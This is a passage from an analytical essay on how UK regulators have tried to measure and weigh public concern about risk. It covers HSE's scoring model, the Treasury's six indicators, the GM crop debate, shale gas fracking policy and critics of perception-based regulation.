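A money value for preventing a death leaves out most of what HSE means by societal concern, so HSE and the Treasury also tried to score the concern itself. Both drew on psychological research that began in the late 1970s.

Mistaken beliefs about death tolls explain at most part of the disagreement between the public and experts about danger. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate the yearly deaths from a range of activities and compared the answers with expert assessments (*Facts and fears*, 1980, summarised in Mansfield's *Gauging Societal Concerns*, 2003). People guessed too low for the big killers and too high for the rare ones, but they put the activities in roughly the right order. Their estimates matched their concern about each activity only loosely, so correcting their figures would leave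 much of that concern in place.

The psychologists found that the other things people care about tend to cluster. Hazards that seem catastrophic also tend to seem uncontrollable and unfair. This cluster is called dread, though it covers more than the fear of a nasty death. New hazards tend to seem poorly understood, hard to observe and slow to take effect, a cluster called unfamiliarity.

The broad finding held up over time. Mansfield lists eight sources from 1980 to 2001 on what drives concern, and seven of them include dread. Studies found that age, gender and personality matter less than choice, dread and trust.

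There is less support for the inference that people want more spent on reducing the risks that concern them most. The Newcastle researchers found that people can clearly dread train accidents without putting a higher value on preventing rail deaths. Michael Spackman, whose review appears in the same report by Chilton and colleagues, suspects that a lack of choice or control has little effect on what people would pay for their own safety, although it strongly affects whether they want the government to regulate. The psychologists also worked largely with average ratings, which can show a clear pattern even when individuals disagree widely.

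### Twenty-six scores and a logic tree

HSE's Risk Policy Unit asked the consultancy AEA Technology whether anyone could build a model to predict societal concern. The consultants completed a spreadsheet model in May 2002. They defined societal concern as society's "views, fears and expectations" about a hazard, which is looser than the definition in the 2001 framework. A high score therefore indicates public unease, and somebody still has to judge whether that unease threatens society and its institutions.

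The users, ideally a small group with a facilitator, discuss 26 features of a hazard and score each from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most worrying. The features include whether the harm is delayed, whether the scientists involved have given bad advice before, and whether it is in the company's interest to control the risk properly. The consultants considered more objective measures, such as column inches in newspapers, but could not find suitable ones for many of the features. A new hazard may also have no press coverage to measure. By using judgement instead, a group can assess a technology before it has hurt anyone, and might do so for advanced AI.

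The spreadsheet then combines the scores through a tree of AND and OR gates, which Mansfield compares to the fault trees engineers use to trace how a system might fail. Broadly, an AND gate needs all its inputs to be high and an OR gate needs only one. At the top of the tree an AND gate joins three conditions for societal concern:

- people cannot make an informed choice to avoid or control the risk
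- enough people feel that they, their peers or their values are at risk
- the risk has some worrying quality, such as dread, inequity or a lack of trust in those who manage it.

Engineers have settled rules for combining probabilities, but these scores are not probabilities. The consultants tried several kinds of arithmetic and kept whatever made each gate behave as they thought it should. That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a group scores smoking at 2 for lack of informed choice, 6 for the size of the risk and 7 for dread. If an AND gate passes on its lowest input, smoking scores 2 and hardly counts as a societal concern. If the gate takes an average, smoking scores 5. (Both rules are simpler than the ones AEA used.)

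The tree also counts some opinions twice. Distrust of scientific advice raises the scores for both lack of trust and lack of informed choice, the latter because people can't use information they don't believe. The perceived size of the risk is one of the three top conditions and also counts towards dread. The consultants found little data on how strongly each feature affects concern, so they based the structure mainly on their own reasoning.

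### Two issues with almost the same score

The model gives a profile of six factors from lower in the tree alongside the overall score. HSE staff used it to compare nuclear power with bicycles in a 2003 presentation, which Spackman reproduces.

| Factor | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No informed choice | 6 | 2 |
| Large perceived risk | 6 | 3 |
| Outrage, chiefly at unfairness or a failed duty of care | 6 | 4 |
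| Dread | 6 | 2.75 |
| No trust in knowledge of the risk | 5.5 | 2 |
| No trust in those managing the risk | 5 | 1 |

The profile is more useful when totals are close than when they confirm an obvious difference, such as the public worrying more about reactors than about bicycles. Mansfield describes two unnamed issues that scored 5.22 and 5.20, a difference too small to be meaningful. The first provoked more dread, but people largely trusted what experts knew about it. They had less faith in the experts on the second.

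The profile can help a regulator choose different types of response for two issues that might look alike from their totals. If people already trust the science, more research or an independent check on it will do little to calm them, and the regulator would do better to reduce their exposure or look for an inherently safer design. An independent check makes much more sense for the issue that scored 5.20. The profile doesn't show how strict the response should be.

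### Testing the model on regulators

The project team and its steering group tested the model first. Staff of Risk Solutions, an AEA subsidiary, who had not worked on the project, then tried it. The main trial was a one-day workshop at which three groups of HSE staff scored 11 issues, including asbestos, stress, fairgrounds, hospital infections, rail overcrowding and adventure activities. They compared the results with an initial intuitive ranking. Participants liked the model and thought it covered all the relevant features, but they warned against relying on the overall score and found most of the value in the discussion.

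The workshop could show only that the model roughly reproduced what HSE staff already believed about the public. If an inspector assumes that people dread asbestos, that assumption will shape both the intuitive ranking and the score for dread, so the two will tend to agree whether or not the inspector is right. Only one group scored each issue, so there was no way to tell whether another group would have scored it differently. The consultants also checked the model against some results in *Facts and fears*, but they had already used that study to choose the features.

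A proper test would ask members of the public to score the same hazards, or would score new hazards and wait to see which caused an outcry. Mansfield lists specially designed surveys and a review by academic experts among the possible next steps. He concedes that the guidance for users might need rewording before lay people could use the model without a facilitator, which is a drawback in a model meant to measure what lay people think.

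### The Treasury's six indicators

The Treasury took a simpler approach in *Managing risks to the public*, a government guide published in June 2005. The guide's concern assessment tool has six indicators, two each for the hazard, its effects and its management. Officials rate each indicator on a five-level scale.

| Indicator | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity and experience | Most people know the hazard well | The risk is wholly new |
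| Understanding | Widespread and detailed | Everyone understands the risk poorly |
| Equity and benefits | Harm and rewards fall fairly | A few people gain at extreme cost to everyone else |
| Fear | Effects are trivial and temporary | Effects are catastrophic, permanent and highly feared |
| Control | People choose the risk and control it fully | Others impose it and people cannot control it at all |
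| Trust | People trust those who create and manage the risk | People trust neither |

The evidence should come from interviews, focus groups, media reports and similar sources. The Treasury advised against turning the tool into a questionnaire, and a footnote helps to explain why. An American health survey had asked how likely people were to catch the AIDS virus from "sharing plates, forks, or glasses" with someone who had it. Fischhoff put the question to a fairly uniform group and then asked what they thought it meant. Most assumed that the sharing took place during one meal, but 39 per cent thought it happened once, 20 per cent several times and 28 per cent routinely. Two people who give nuclear waste the same score may likewise have quite different things in mind.

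The Treasury chose not to add the six levels together, explaining that the indicators overlap and that a total would hide the origins of the concern and the differences between groups. That is a fair criticism of any overall score, including AEA's.

However, the scales are flawed because the Treasury put ethical objection under fear, where effects that "raise ethical concerns" sit at level 4, one step below catastrophe. Someone who objects to genetic modification on principle, and expects no harm from it, would score very low on a scale of fear. Yet in the 2001 framework, a belief that nobody should run a risk at all is one of two grounds on which HSE might treat the risk as intolerable.

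It is unclear whether the tool is still official guidance. It supplemented the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal guide, and the UK government has since withdrawn every edition before 2026. The current edition still has a collection of supplementary guidance. A commercial catalogue lists what appears to be the 2005 HM Treasury document as current, but this is poor evidence that anyone in government still uses it.

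### One commission, two reports

HSE had also commissioned two pairs of academics to work out what societal concern meant, as a single project. According to Spackman, the pairs held such incompatible views that HSE published two reports in 2002.

David Ball and Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen called "societal concerns" a "nebulous" term in *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, according to HSE's summary of the report. They divided these concerns into 12 categories and concluded that some are more legitimate than others, so a regulator must first find out which kind it faces. They wanted HSE to look into the motives of companies, politicians and campaigners who might exploit public concern, and to hear from the people who would pay for any new rule. They thought HSE should keep using cost-benefit analysis but be open about its limits.

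They also sorted the convictions that people bring to an argument about risk. A "reasoned prejudice" is a position that its holder has thought about and is prepared to revise, whereas a "blinkered prejudice" is held regardless of any argument against it. On this view, regulators should give weight only to reasoned convictions and to basic assumptions that everyone needs, such as that heavy objects fall. Spackman objects that people will disagree about which convictions are reasoned. A supporter of genetically modified crops may think an opponent's view blinkered, and the opponent may think the same of the supporter's. A regulator can still use the distinction in a meeting by asking people what evidence would change their minds.

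John Adams, a geographer, and the anthropologist Michael Thompson went much further in *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*. They called risk subjective, a word for "a future that exists only in the imagination", as HSE's summary puts it. They distinguished risks that anyone can see, such as climbing a tree, from those that people perceive with the help of science, such as cholera, and from "virtual" risks on which scientists disagree or admit ignorance. Mobile phones were an example of a virtual risk at the time. Where science cannot settle the matter, people fall back on their general outlook. Adams and Thompson, following a theory from anthropology, described four outlooks:

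- individualists prefer to leave things to the market
- egalitarians, often environmental campaigners, distrust it
- hierarchists trust the authorities
- fatalists stay out of the argument.

On this view, society has no single opinion for a regulator to measure. Suppose half of a group trusts a company completely and gives it 1 for lack of trust, while the other half gives it 7. The average is 4, a middling score that nobody in the group gave. Mansfield suggests running AEA's model separately with each score when a group disagrees, which preserves the disagreement but produces two answers.

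Adams and Thompson concluded that HSE should abandon cost-benefit analysis and become a "clumsy institution", one that listens to every outlook and stops looking for the best solution. Spackman is scathing about this, arguing that a regulator still has to decide something after it has listened, and that without a way of comparing outcomes it will side with whoever tells the most persuasive story. He also cannot see where HSE's own examples of adventure centres, gas mains and train protection would fit among the three types of risk. Simmons (2018), in *Using Cultural Theory to Navigate the Policy Process*, finds that research based on the four outlooks often uses superficial classifications and lacks usable measures, though he proposes some measures of his own.

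Adams and Thompson were right that an average can hide a conflict. This is a reason to report different groups' scores separately, as the Treasury's tool allows, but not a reason for HSE to stop counting deaths and costs.

### From a score to a standard

A regulator cannot work out how much to spend from a score for concern. In an example in the Treasury's guide, £25 million to £38 million would be an acceptable cost for a measure that would prevent 25 road deaths. Suppose that such a measure costs £60 million and the public is at level 5 for both fear and trust. Under the guide, strong concern might justify paying more than the benchmark, but the regulator could not tell from the two scores whether it justifies paying £22 million above the top of that range.

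HSE once put a figure on the extra weight. In a 2002 paper that Spackman reviews, Hirst and Carter proposed a rough measure of the danger from major industrial sites. They multiplied the yearly frequency of each possible accident by the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.4, and added the results. In the earlier example of two factories, falls at one kill one person every 100 years on average, and an explosion at the other kills 50 people every 5,000 years. Both average 0.01 deaths a year, but the falls score 0.01 and the explosion scores about 0.048, nearly five times as much.

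Hirst and Carter chose the power of 1.4 by judgement, because it usually multiplied the weight of an accident by less than ten, which they thought reasonable. A power of 2, which others had used, would have made the explosion count 50 times as much as the falls. Spackman points out that Hirst and Carter had no evidence of what weight the public would choose, so the formula mainly makes an official judgement consistent from one site to the next.

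Spackman thinks AEA's model has some value but is little help in setting standards, because it covers what alarms people about a hazard and not what they would want done once they knew the costs. He suggests separating the parts of societal concern and treating them differently. In his view, officials should resist companies or campaign groups that use safety to disguise another aim, answer anxiety with better communication, and set standards that reflect widely shared ethical preferences, such as giving children extra protection.

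The calculation can directly include some of the cost of public anger. After a disaster the country pays for inquiries, ministers' time and sometimes an excessive reaction, such as the speed restrictions that followed Hatfield. If the explosion that kills 50 people would also cost £200 million in this way, preventing it is worth another £40,000 a year, four times the £10,000 for the deaths themselves. Oddly, this method requires a company to spend more on prevention when ministers are more likely to overreact.

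The Treasury recommended asking the public directly about any concern that remained. Officials should first check whether better communication or more public involvement would address it at lower cost. If not, they should tell people what the measure would cost and what else the money could do, then ask whether it is still worth it. If the public thinks so, that may be a legitimate reason to adopt the measure, and officials should review the decision periodically in case opinion changes. For adventure centres, this would have meant asking a cross-section of the public to choose between licensing and other ways of spending about £1.1 million a year to protect children.

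## Genetically modified crops and shale gas

In 2003 the UK government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. A decade later, ministers promoted shale gas mainly by explaining why it was safe. Official experts had found the main risks low or manageable in both cases, but many people objected, often for reasons that had little to do with safety.

### From the laboratory to the field

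HSE regulates the "contained use" of GM organisms, which means work with them in a laboratory, factory or similar place with barriers to stop them escaping. The rules sort this work into four classes by risk, and a laboratory needs official consent before starting work in the top two. In the 2001 framework, HSE says the high standard of control reflects societal concerns. Containment addresses most of these concerns, because it keeps the organism away from the public and the laboratory can destroy it if something goes wrong.

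A GM crop in a field is harder to contain because pollen and seed travel. Environment ministers, not HSE, decide whether to allow it. Neighbours may also lose money while someone else gains. UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) explains that new EU rules required a GM label on food with an accidental GM content of 0.9 per cent or more, but organic certifiers worked to a limit of 0.1 per cent. An organic farmer whose crop picked up 0.5 per cent GM content from the farm next door could therefore sell it without a GM label but not as organic, which is unfair to the farmer even if the crop is safe to eat.

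### The GM Nation? debate

The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for six weeks from 3 June 2003. Nine discussion workshops, eight of them with people who had taken no part in the controversy, had helped set its questions. The government also commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits.

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005), by the debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, reports that about 20,000 people went to more than 600 meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. The trade news site Just Food reported that more than half of the participants opposed growing GM crops under any circumstances and 86 per cent did not want to eat GM food.

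Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so people with strong views were more likely to take part. The organisers had expected this and recruited 77 other people, a rough cross-section of the population, to meet in ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members did their own research in between.

The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that these people also opposed early commercial growing of GM crops, but wanted to delay the crops rather than abandon them. By the second meeting they were more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. This counts against the idea that people object only because they lack information, though they chose much of what they read.

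The organisers first presented the small groups as a control showing that the open meetings did not reflect only activists' views. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*, and the organisers then played the claim down. The organisers were right to do so, since even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The University of East Anglia made a much better check by commissioning the pollster MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that only 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent neither supported nor opposed it. MORI also asked about several of the grounds for concern in HSE's framework.

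| Statement about GM food | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It has unknown consequences | 74% | 6% |
| It poses risks to future generations | 54% | 10% |
| Its risks fall unfairly on particular groups | 33% | 19% |
| The idea of it fills me with dread | 31% | 40% |
| I am confident the government regulates it adequately | 19% | 55% |

Uncertainty and distrust were far more common than dread. Calming people's fears, or repeating that nobody had yet fallen ill, would therefore have left most of the concern unaddressed.

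*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the survey with the open questionnaires and confirmed that the volunteers did not fully represent the public, many of whom were ambivalent. MORI's earlier polls had found 56 per cent opposed in February 2003 and 46 per cent in June. National opposition may therefore have been falling while the small groups became more worried. But the later survey first asked several other questions about GM food, which could have affected the answers.

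Politicians still treated the volunteers' answers as public opinion. The Conservative spokesman John Whittingdale told the Commons that the debate showed 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial growing of GM crops.

### Weeds, wildlife and the decision of 2004

A 26-member panel under the government's chief scientific adviser reviewed the science and found that the GM crops and foods then available posed a very low risk to human health. The panel was less sure about their effects on wildlife. English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, had raised concerns about wildlife in 1998, and the government had set up large field trials in response.

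The farm-scale trials compared conventional crops with GM varieties that could survive weedkillers that kill most plants. Farmers killed more weeds in the fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape, which left fewer insects and fewer seeds for birds. GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize. Critics objected that the maize comparison favoured the GM crop because farmers had sprayed much of the ordinary maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to phase out. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, replied that independent scientists had looked at this problem and still thought the result valid.

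Beckett announced the decision on 9 March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). The UK would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape under the weedkiller regimes tested. It would accept the maize in principle, provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and that the company monitored changes in weedkiller use on conventional maize. When Whittingdale asked what the debate had been for, Beckett answered that the people who proposed it had never meant it as "some kind of referendum".

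Physical evidence explains the decision to reject two GM crops and accept a third better than public opinion does. People in the debate were uneasy about GM crops in general, which doesn't explain why the three were treated differently. Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. Leaked minutes of a Cabinet committee suggest that ministers knew the public was unlikely to welcome their choice.

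Public concern helps to explain why GM crops faced such a demanding test. Beckett said that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional, and that the government had far less influence over how farmers grew conventional crops. If harm to wildlife had been the only reason for control, the worst conventional crop would have needed it at least as much as the GM crops. Ministers could not treat the two kinds of crop alike, because EU law required a separate assessment of each GM crop. But that requirement applied because of the technology used to produce the crop, not the damage it did.

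Bayer CropScience, the maize's maker, withdrew it within weeks, and it never reached British farms. By April, Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) welcomed the fact that GM crops had no realistic prospect of being grown commercially for several years. In its economic study, the government had already warned that public attitudes and supermarket policies would limit the profit from GM crops. Members of the British Retail Consortium stocked no own-brand food with GM ingredients. Objectors to GM food probably had more effect as shoppers than as participants in the debate.

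### Looser rules for precision-bred plants

The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 relaxed the law for some newer techniques. It applies to precision-bred organisms, whose genetic changes could also have come about through traditional breeding or natural processes. A wheat plant may qualify if a scientist edits one of its own genes to switch it off, because a chance mutation could do the same. A wheat plant with a working jellyfish gene would not qualify and would remain subject to the GM rules.

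The full system for precision-bred plants opened in England in November 2025. Developers notify the environment department before a field trial but do not need the permit that a GM trial requires. Before selling a plant, they need confirmation that it is precision-bred and a separate authorisation for use in food or animal feed. Shops do not have to label the food as precision-bred.

The scientific case for the change is that two plants with the same genetic alteration should pose the same risk, however the alteration arose. This is a good answer to concerns about toxicity and a partial answer to the objection that it is wrong to put genes from one species into another. It does not address people's distrust of the companies or their wish to avoid the product. In 2004 Beckett told MPs that customers wanted clear labelling "so that they can make their own choices". A large majority of the individuals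 who answered a government consultation in 2021 wanted to keep the GM rules for these organisms. They were self-selected, like the GM Nation? volunteers, but so were the respondents HSE relied on to justify licensing adventure centres.

In 2026 trade has become the main threat to the English rules. The UK and the EU have been negotiating an agreement to reduce checks on food and farm products. *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026) reported in June that a court ruling could weaken the government's attempt to get an exception for gene-edited crops. In September the farming minister, Stephen Morgan, promised to protect agricultural innovation in the talks (Morrison, 2026, *UK vows to protect agri-tech regulatory freedom under EU food deal*).

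The European Commission's *Draft Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* would apply EU rules on GM organisms in the UK, except in areas it exempts, and UK rules would change whenever the EU's did. Morrison (2026) explains in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* that England can keep its precision-breeding system until 2028, but that the system's future after that is uncertain because the EU is bringing in a more restrictive one. The public may therefore get stricter rules as a by-product of easier food exports, without anyone having found a new danger or consulted them again.

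### Shale gas and the promise of good practice

Companies extract shale gas by fracking, which involves drilling into deep rock and pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack it. In 2011 fracking at Preese Hall in Lancashire set off two small earthquakes, of magnitudes 2.3 and 1.5. Work stopped, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the risks.

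The two academies reported in 2012 that the UK could manage the health, safety and environmental risks effectively "as long as operational best practices are implemented and enforced through regulation". They expected any tremors to be no stronger than those coal mining had caused. That December the energy secretary, Edward Davey, said that appropriate controls were available and that he was prepared in principle to approve new fracking. Under those controls, a company had to stop pumping after a tremor of magnitude 0.5, which is normally too weak for anyone to feel.

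Ministers then set out to persuade the public. A new government office for unconventional gas and oil described public engagement as "helping people understand the facts". The prime minister, David Cameron, expected public support once residents saw the benefits and felt reassured about the environment.

### Forty-eight people discuss fracking

A few weeks after Davey's decision, a research team tested that expectation in six discussion groups in Newcastle, Nottingham and Lancashire. Williams, Macnaghten and colleagues (2015), in *Framing ‘fracking’*, report the results. Each group had eight members with something in common:

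- allotment holders
- mothers of young children
- members of local history societies
- former miners
- people from the Lancashire Wildlife Trust
- parents of university students.

The team recruited participants for a discussion of technology, energy and the environment without mentioning fracking, which many had never heard of. Each group talked for two hours. After a general conversation about energy, a researcher showed them descriptions of fracking, then claims about its benefits, then claims about its risks. The material included a headline about a "wonder gas" that could cut bills and a picture of a flaming tap from the anti-fracking film *Gasland*.

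The allotment holders and former miners began with some optimism. The miners asked how many jobs there would be and who would get them, but lost hope as they discussed who would benefit. They did not believe gas bills would fall, because they expected the companies to keep the savings. The mothers were angry that nobody had told them about something so big. One Lancashire parent felt like "a guinea pig". Some of the history society members would not weigh risks against benefits because they objected to burning more fossil fuel.

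The groups doubted how much the experts knew about safety. When the researcher showed them three ways fracking might contaminate water, some replied that there could be others nobody had thought of. The history society members and the parents also thought it naive to assume companies would always follow best practice. This doubt is one of HSE's two grounds for treating a risk as intolerable.

Williams and colleagues grouped the objections under four themes: distrust of companies and government, exclusion from the decision, a sense that the country was drifting into fracking without thinking, and pessimism about what experts could know. They argue that a safety assessment cannot answer the first three. That seems right, since a lower estimate of the chance of an earthquake does not address the objection that a company will keep the profits.

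The study describes people's reasons well, but it cannot show how common they were. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and more sceptical than respondents to national surveys at the time. They suggest that longer discussion brought out doubts that surveys recorded only later, after protests at Balcombe in Sussex in the summer of 2013. But discussing the risks last, with pictures of burning tap water, could also have made participants more negative. A second set of groups that heard about the risks before the benefits would have helped to separate these explanations.

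### The same worries about different technologies

Macnaghten had also reviewed 17 UK public dialogues on science and technology. He found five recurring concerns: the purpose of a technology, trust, inclusion, the speed of change and fairness. The shale gas study reports that its own themes closely match these. Macnaghten worked on both, so the match is not fully independent evidence, but the GM survey also found more distrust than dread.

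Consultation on nanotechnology, which uses materials and devices built at the scale of molecules, found similar worries before most people knew what it was. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that only 19 per cent of people in a January 2004 survey could offer any definition of it. Most of those who could define it expected it to improve life, and only 4 per cent expected it to make things worse. Workshop participants were enthusiastic about some uses, but asked whom they could trust to control the technology and worried about "messing with the building blocks of nature".

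Governments can learn a good deal from such dialogues about how to introduce a technology, such as who should regulate it and how openly, but the dialogues are less useful for deciding which technologies to restrict. If people raise the same concerns about GM crops, nanotechnology and shale gas, a regulator cannot tell from those concerns alone that one needs a ban and another only a label. The regulator would also have to know whether the distrust is deserved in each case, and what the technology could do if the worst suspicions were true. Pidgeon warns against confusing campaign groups and companies with the public, and adds that not every public attitude is a legitimate basis for policy. He leaves open how ministers should choose when science, economics and public debate support different decisions.

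### The moratorium and the promise of local support

Lancashire County Council refused the energy company Cuadrilla permission to frack at Preston New Road in 2015, but the communities secretary overruled it the following year. Fracking began there in October 2018. It repeatedly set off tremors above the magnitude 0.5 limit, including one of 2.9 in August 2019. That November the government announced a moratorium in England, after the Oil and Gas Authority, which licensed the industry, found that nobody could accurately predict how likely or how large such tremors would be.

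The government had a sound physical reason to stop fracking. Its controls assumed that a company could halt in time to prevent a larger tremor, but the largest one came after pumping had paused. The sceptics in the discussion groups had been partly right, though they had worried more about companies breaking the rules than about the rules failing. The announcement also came less than six weeks before a general election, when fracking was unpopular in seats the government wanted to win. The evidence and the politics both favoured stopping, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

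The two reversals of fracking policy in 2022 are easier to interpret. Both were political, since the science hardly changed in the few weeks between them. Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium in September, during an energy crisis, and promised that fracking would go ahead only with local support. The British Geological Survey had just advised that forecasting the tremors fracking causes remained a scientific challenge. In October ministers promised to consult on how to establish local consent, but Truss resigned the next day, and Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium within a week.

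Friends of the Earth notes in *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* that the moratorium was still a policy rather than a law in 2026, and warns that the Reform party wants more drilling. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised a permanent ban, according to 350.org's *Ban fracking*. In November the government announced an Energy Independence Bill to end new licences for oil and gas exploration in the North Sea (Mishra, 2026, *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*). Campaigners hope to use the Bill to ban fracking too (CPRE, *The Energy Independence Bill: our chance to end fracking for good*).

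The government does not intend to ban every kind of fracking. In September the energy minister Martin McCluskey distinguished shale gas fracking from techniques that use less fluid, according to Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026). The statutory definition covers only operations that use more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid at any one stage, or more than 10,000 in total. A company that used 900 cubic metres at each of five stages would fall outside it. A volume limit makes some sense as a response to concern about earthquakes, since less fluid will usually disturb the rock less, but not as a response to objections to fossil fuels or to the company's motives, which apply equally to a smaller well.

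### What would count as public consent?

Neither case included a test of public consent that could have given a clear answer. For GM crops, the government promised to listen but never said what level of opposition would change its mind. MORI's figures for 2003 put support for GM food at 13 per cent and opposition at 36 per cent. Those figures could have justified either decision, depending on whether consent means that most people support a technology or only that most people do not oppose it.

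The promise on shale gas sounded more definite because it made local support a condition, but ministers did not settle who counted as local. If 300 of the 500 adults living near a proposed well oppose it, while 60 per cent of the 100,000 adults in the wider district favour it because they expect jobs and lower council tax, the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. Those closest to the well have the strongest claim to be asked because they bear most of the noise, traffic and tremors.

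Ministers would also have had to decide who would ask for consent, whether payments to residents could be part of the offer, and whether people could withdraw their consent after a tremor. Local consent would still not have addressed objections based on climate change, since a village cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere affected by the emissions. Under HSE's rule, those objections would go to Parliament. A government that makes public consent a condition, as campaigners now also ask for superintelligence, needs to set these terms before it knows the public's answer. Otherwise, it can choose the definition of consent that suits a decision it has already made.

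## Critics of giving weight to public perception, and the replies

People who doubted that companies could control fracking turned out to be partly right about the tremors. Critics of regulating in response to public concern think a government should not count on such doubts proving right. Much of the argument took place in the United States, where lawyers and psychologists agreed on a good deal of the evidence about how people judge danger but disagreed about how elected governments should respond to it. The critics' objections apply equally to HSE's framework.

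### Lives lost to feared but small risks

Stephen Breyer (1995) argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that spending heavily on a small risk that frightens people can leave larger risks untouched. Zubler's (1994) review recounts several of his examples. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, spending an extra $9.3 million raised the number of days a year that a child could eat the dirt before coming to harm, from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no child was likely to eat any dirt, and everyone involved agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000.

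Breyer also compared how much different rules cost per life saved. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life, while a rule on hazardous waste implied spending $4.2 billion to avert one death. At the cabin-fire rate, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 lives. No regulator could find ways to save that many lives so cheaply, but even at $10 million per life the same money would save 420.

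Some precautions directly cause deaths. Breyer cites sewage rules designed to save one life every five years. The rules encouraged operators to burn the waste instead, which would have caused two more cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved.

Breyer argued that public fear, lawmaking and scientific uncertainty reinforce one another. People misjudge a danger, and Congress responds with strict laws. Scientists then have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions they cannot prove, which makes the resulting rules look arbitrary. The public trusts the system less and presses for still stricter laws. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across the whole government. Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist" at his confirmation hearings. Breyer had already replied to that charge in his book, arguing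 that Congress and the public can control one published set of criteria more easily than many separate decisions.

The best reply is that people want more from safety policy than preventing deaths. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, accept this even though they share many of Breyer's worries. They say that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power stations, the government need not automatically put bicycles first. People may reasonably see the two risks as different in kind, provided they have thought about it and have the facts roughly right.

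This reply is a defence of some expensive rules, but not of the worst ones. Even someone who cares about fairness as well as the number of deaths has no reason to want the sewage rules, because they fail by their own standard. Train protection is a harder case because it did make passengers safer, even if the same money could have prevented more deaths on the roads.

### How a fear can outrun the evidence

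People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein, an economist and a lawyer, argue that it can combine with social pressure to produce an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

Part of the process is a reasonable response to ignorance. Suppose the residents of a street decide one after another whether a nearby waste site is dangerous. Each has private information that is right two times in three, and each hears what the earlier residents concluded. If the first two say the site is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own information is reassuring, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same reasoning applies to everyone after her, so a petition signed by a hundred residents may reflect only the first two people's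 evidence. If the site is in fact safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two are both wrong, and everyone after them will then be wrong too.

Other people join in to protect their reputations. They may doubt that the site is dangerous but keep quiet so that their neighbours don't think them callous. Kuran and Sunstein call those who deliberately set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and find them in companies and government as well as campaign groups. Many of these entrepreneurs sincerely believe what they say, partly because everyone around them believes it too.

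Kuran and Sunstein use Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, as one of their main examples. Commentators compared it to the Vietnam War because the waste included dioxin, which was also in the defoliant Agent Orange. Newspapers reported dioxin at 250 to 5,000 times the level the US environmental regulator considered safe. Kuran and Sunstein think such comparisons alarmed people more than the scientific data justified.

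*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues, proposes a wider theory that covers fears that are too weak as well as too strong. Journalists, officials and social groups can strengthen or weaken the message people get about a hazard, and the public reaction may have further effects, such as lost sales or new laws. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that can collect in houses, is an example of a weakened message. Breyer cites a 1990 study in which experts ranked radon as a serious risk but the public showed little concern. A regulator who responded only to public concern would therefore do too little about radon.

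The reply to this objection is that true beliefs spread in the same way. Kuran and Sunstein's own list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights as well as McCarthyism. They say campaigners often do good by drawing attention to problems others have ignored or been afraid to mention. In Britain, the press amplified early worries that the government was complacent about BSE, and those worries were well founded.

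A fear stirred up by a campaign may still be correct, but the number of people repeating a claim is poor evidence for it. If 10,000 people send HSE the same letter about a chemical, HSE learns that many people care, but it may have only one argument to assess.

Kuran and Sunstein want to give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands, and to give the public a scientific database where anyone can check a risk. Such protection also slows the response when the public is right. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a paper on the Brookings Institution's website, argues that most reform proposals conflict with responsiveness to voters, the principle that matters most to elected officials when they design programmes. It concludes that the only plausible way to make policy more coherent is to give agencies more resources, so that they have greater control over which risks reach the public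 agenda.

### When precautions make people more worried

HSE believes that strict rules usually reassure people, but a precaution can also alarm them. If the government tells parents to limit their children's use of mobile phones, some parents will conclude that it knows of a danger they do not.

The psychologists Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz found in *The precautionary principle and risk perception* (2005) that telling people about precautionary measures against electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts could increase their concern and lower their trust in the protection of public health. This is a problem for any regulator that acts mainly to calm the public. But the participants were reacting to written descriptions, and people who live for years under a well-run system of inspection may react differently.

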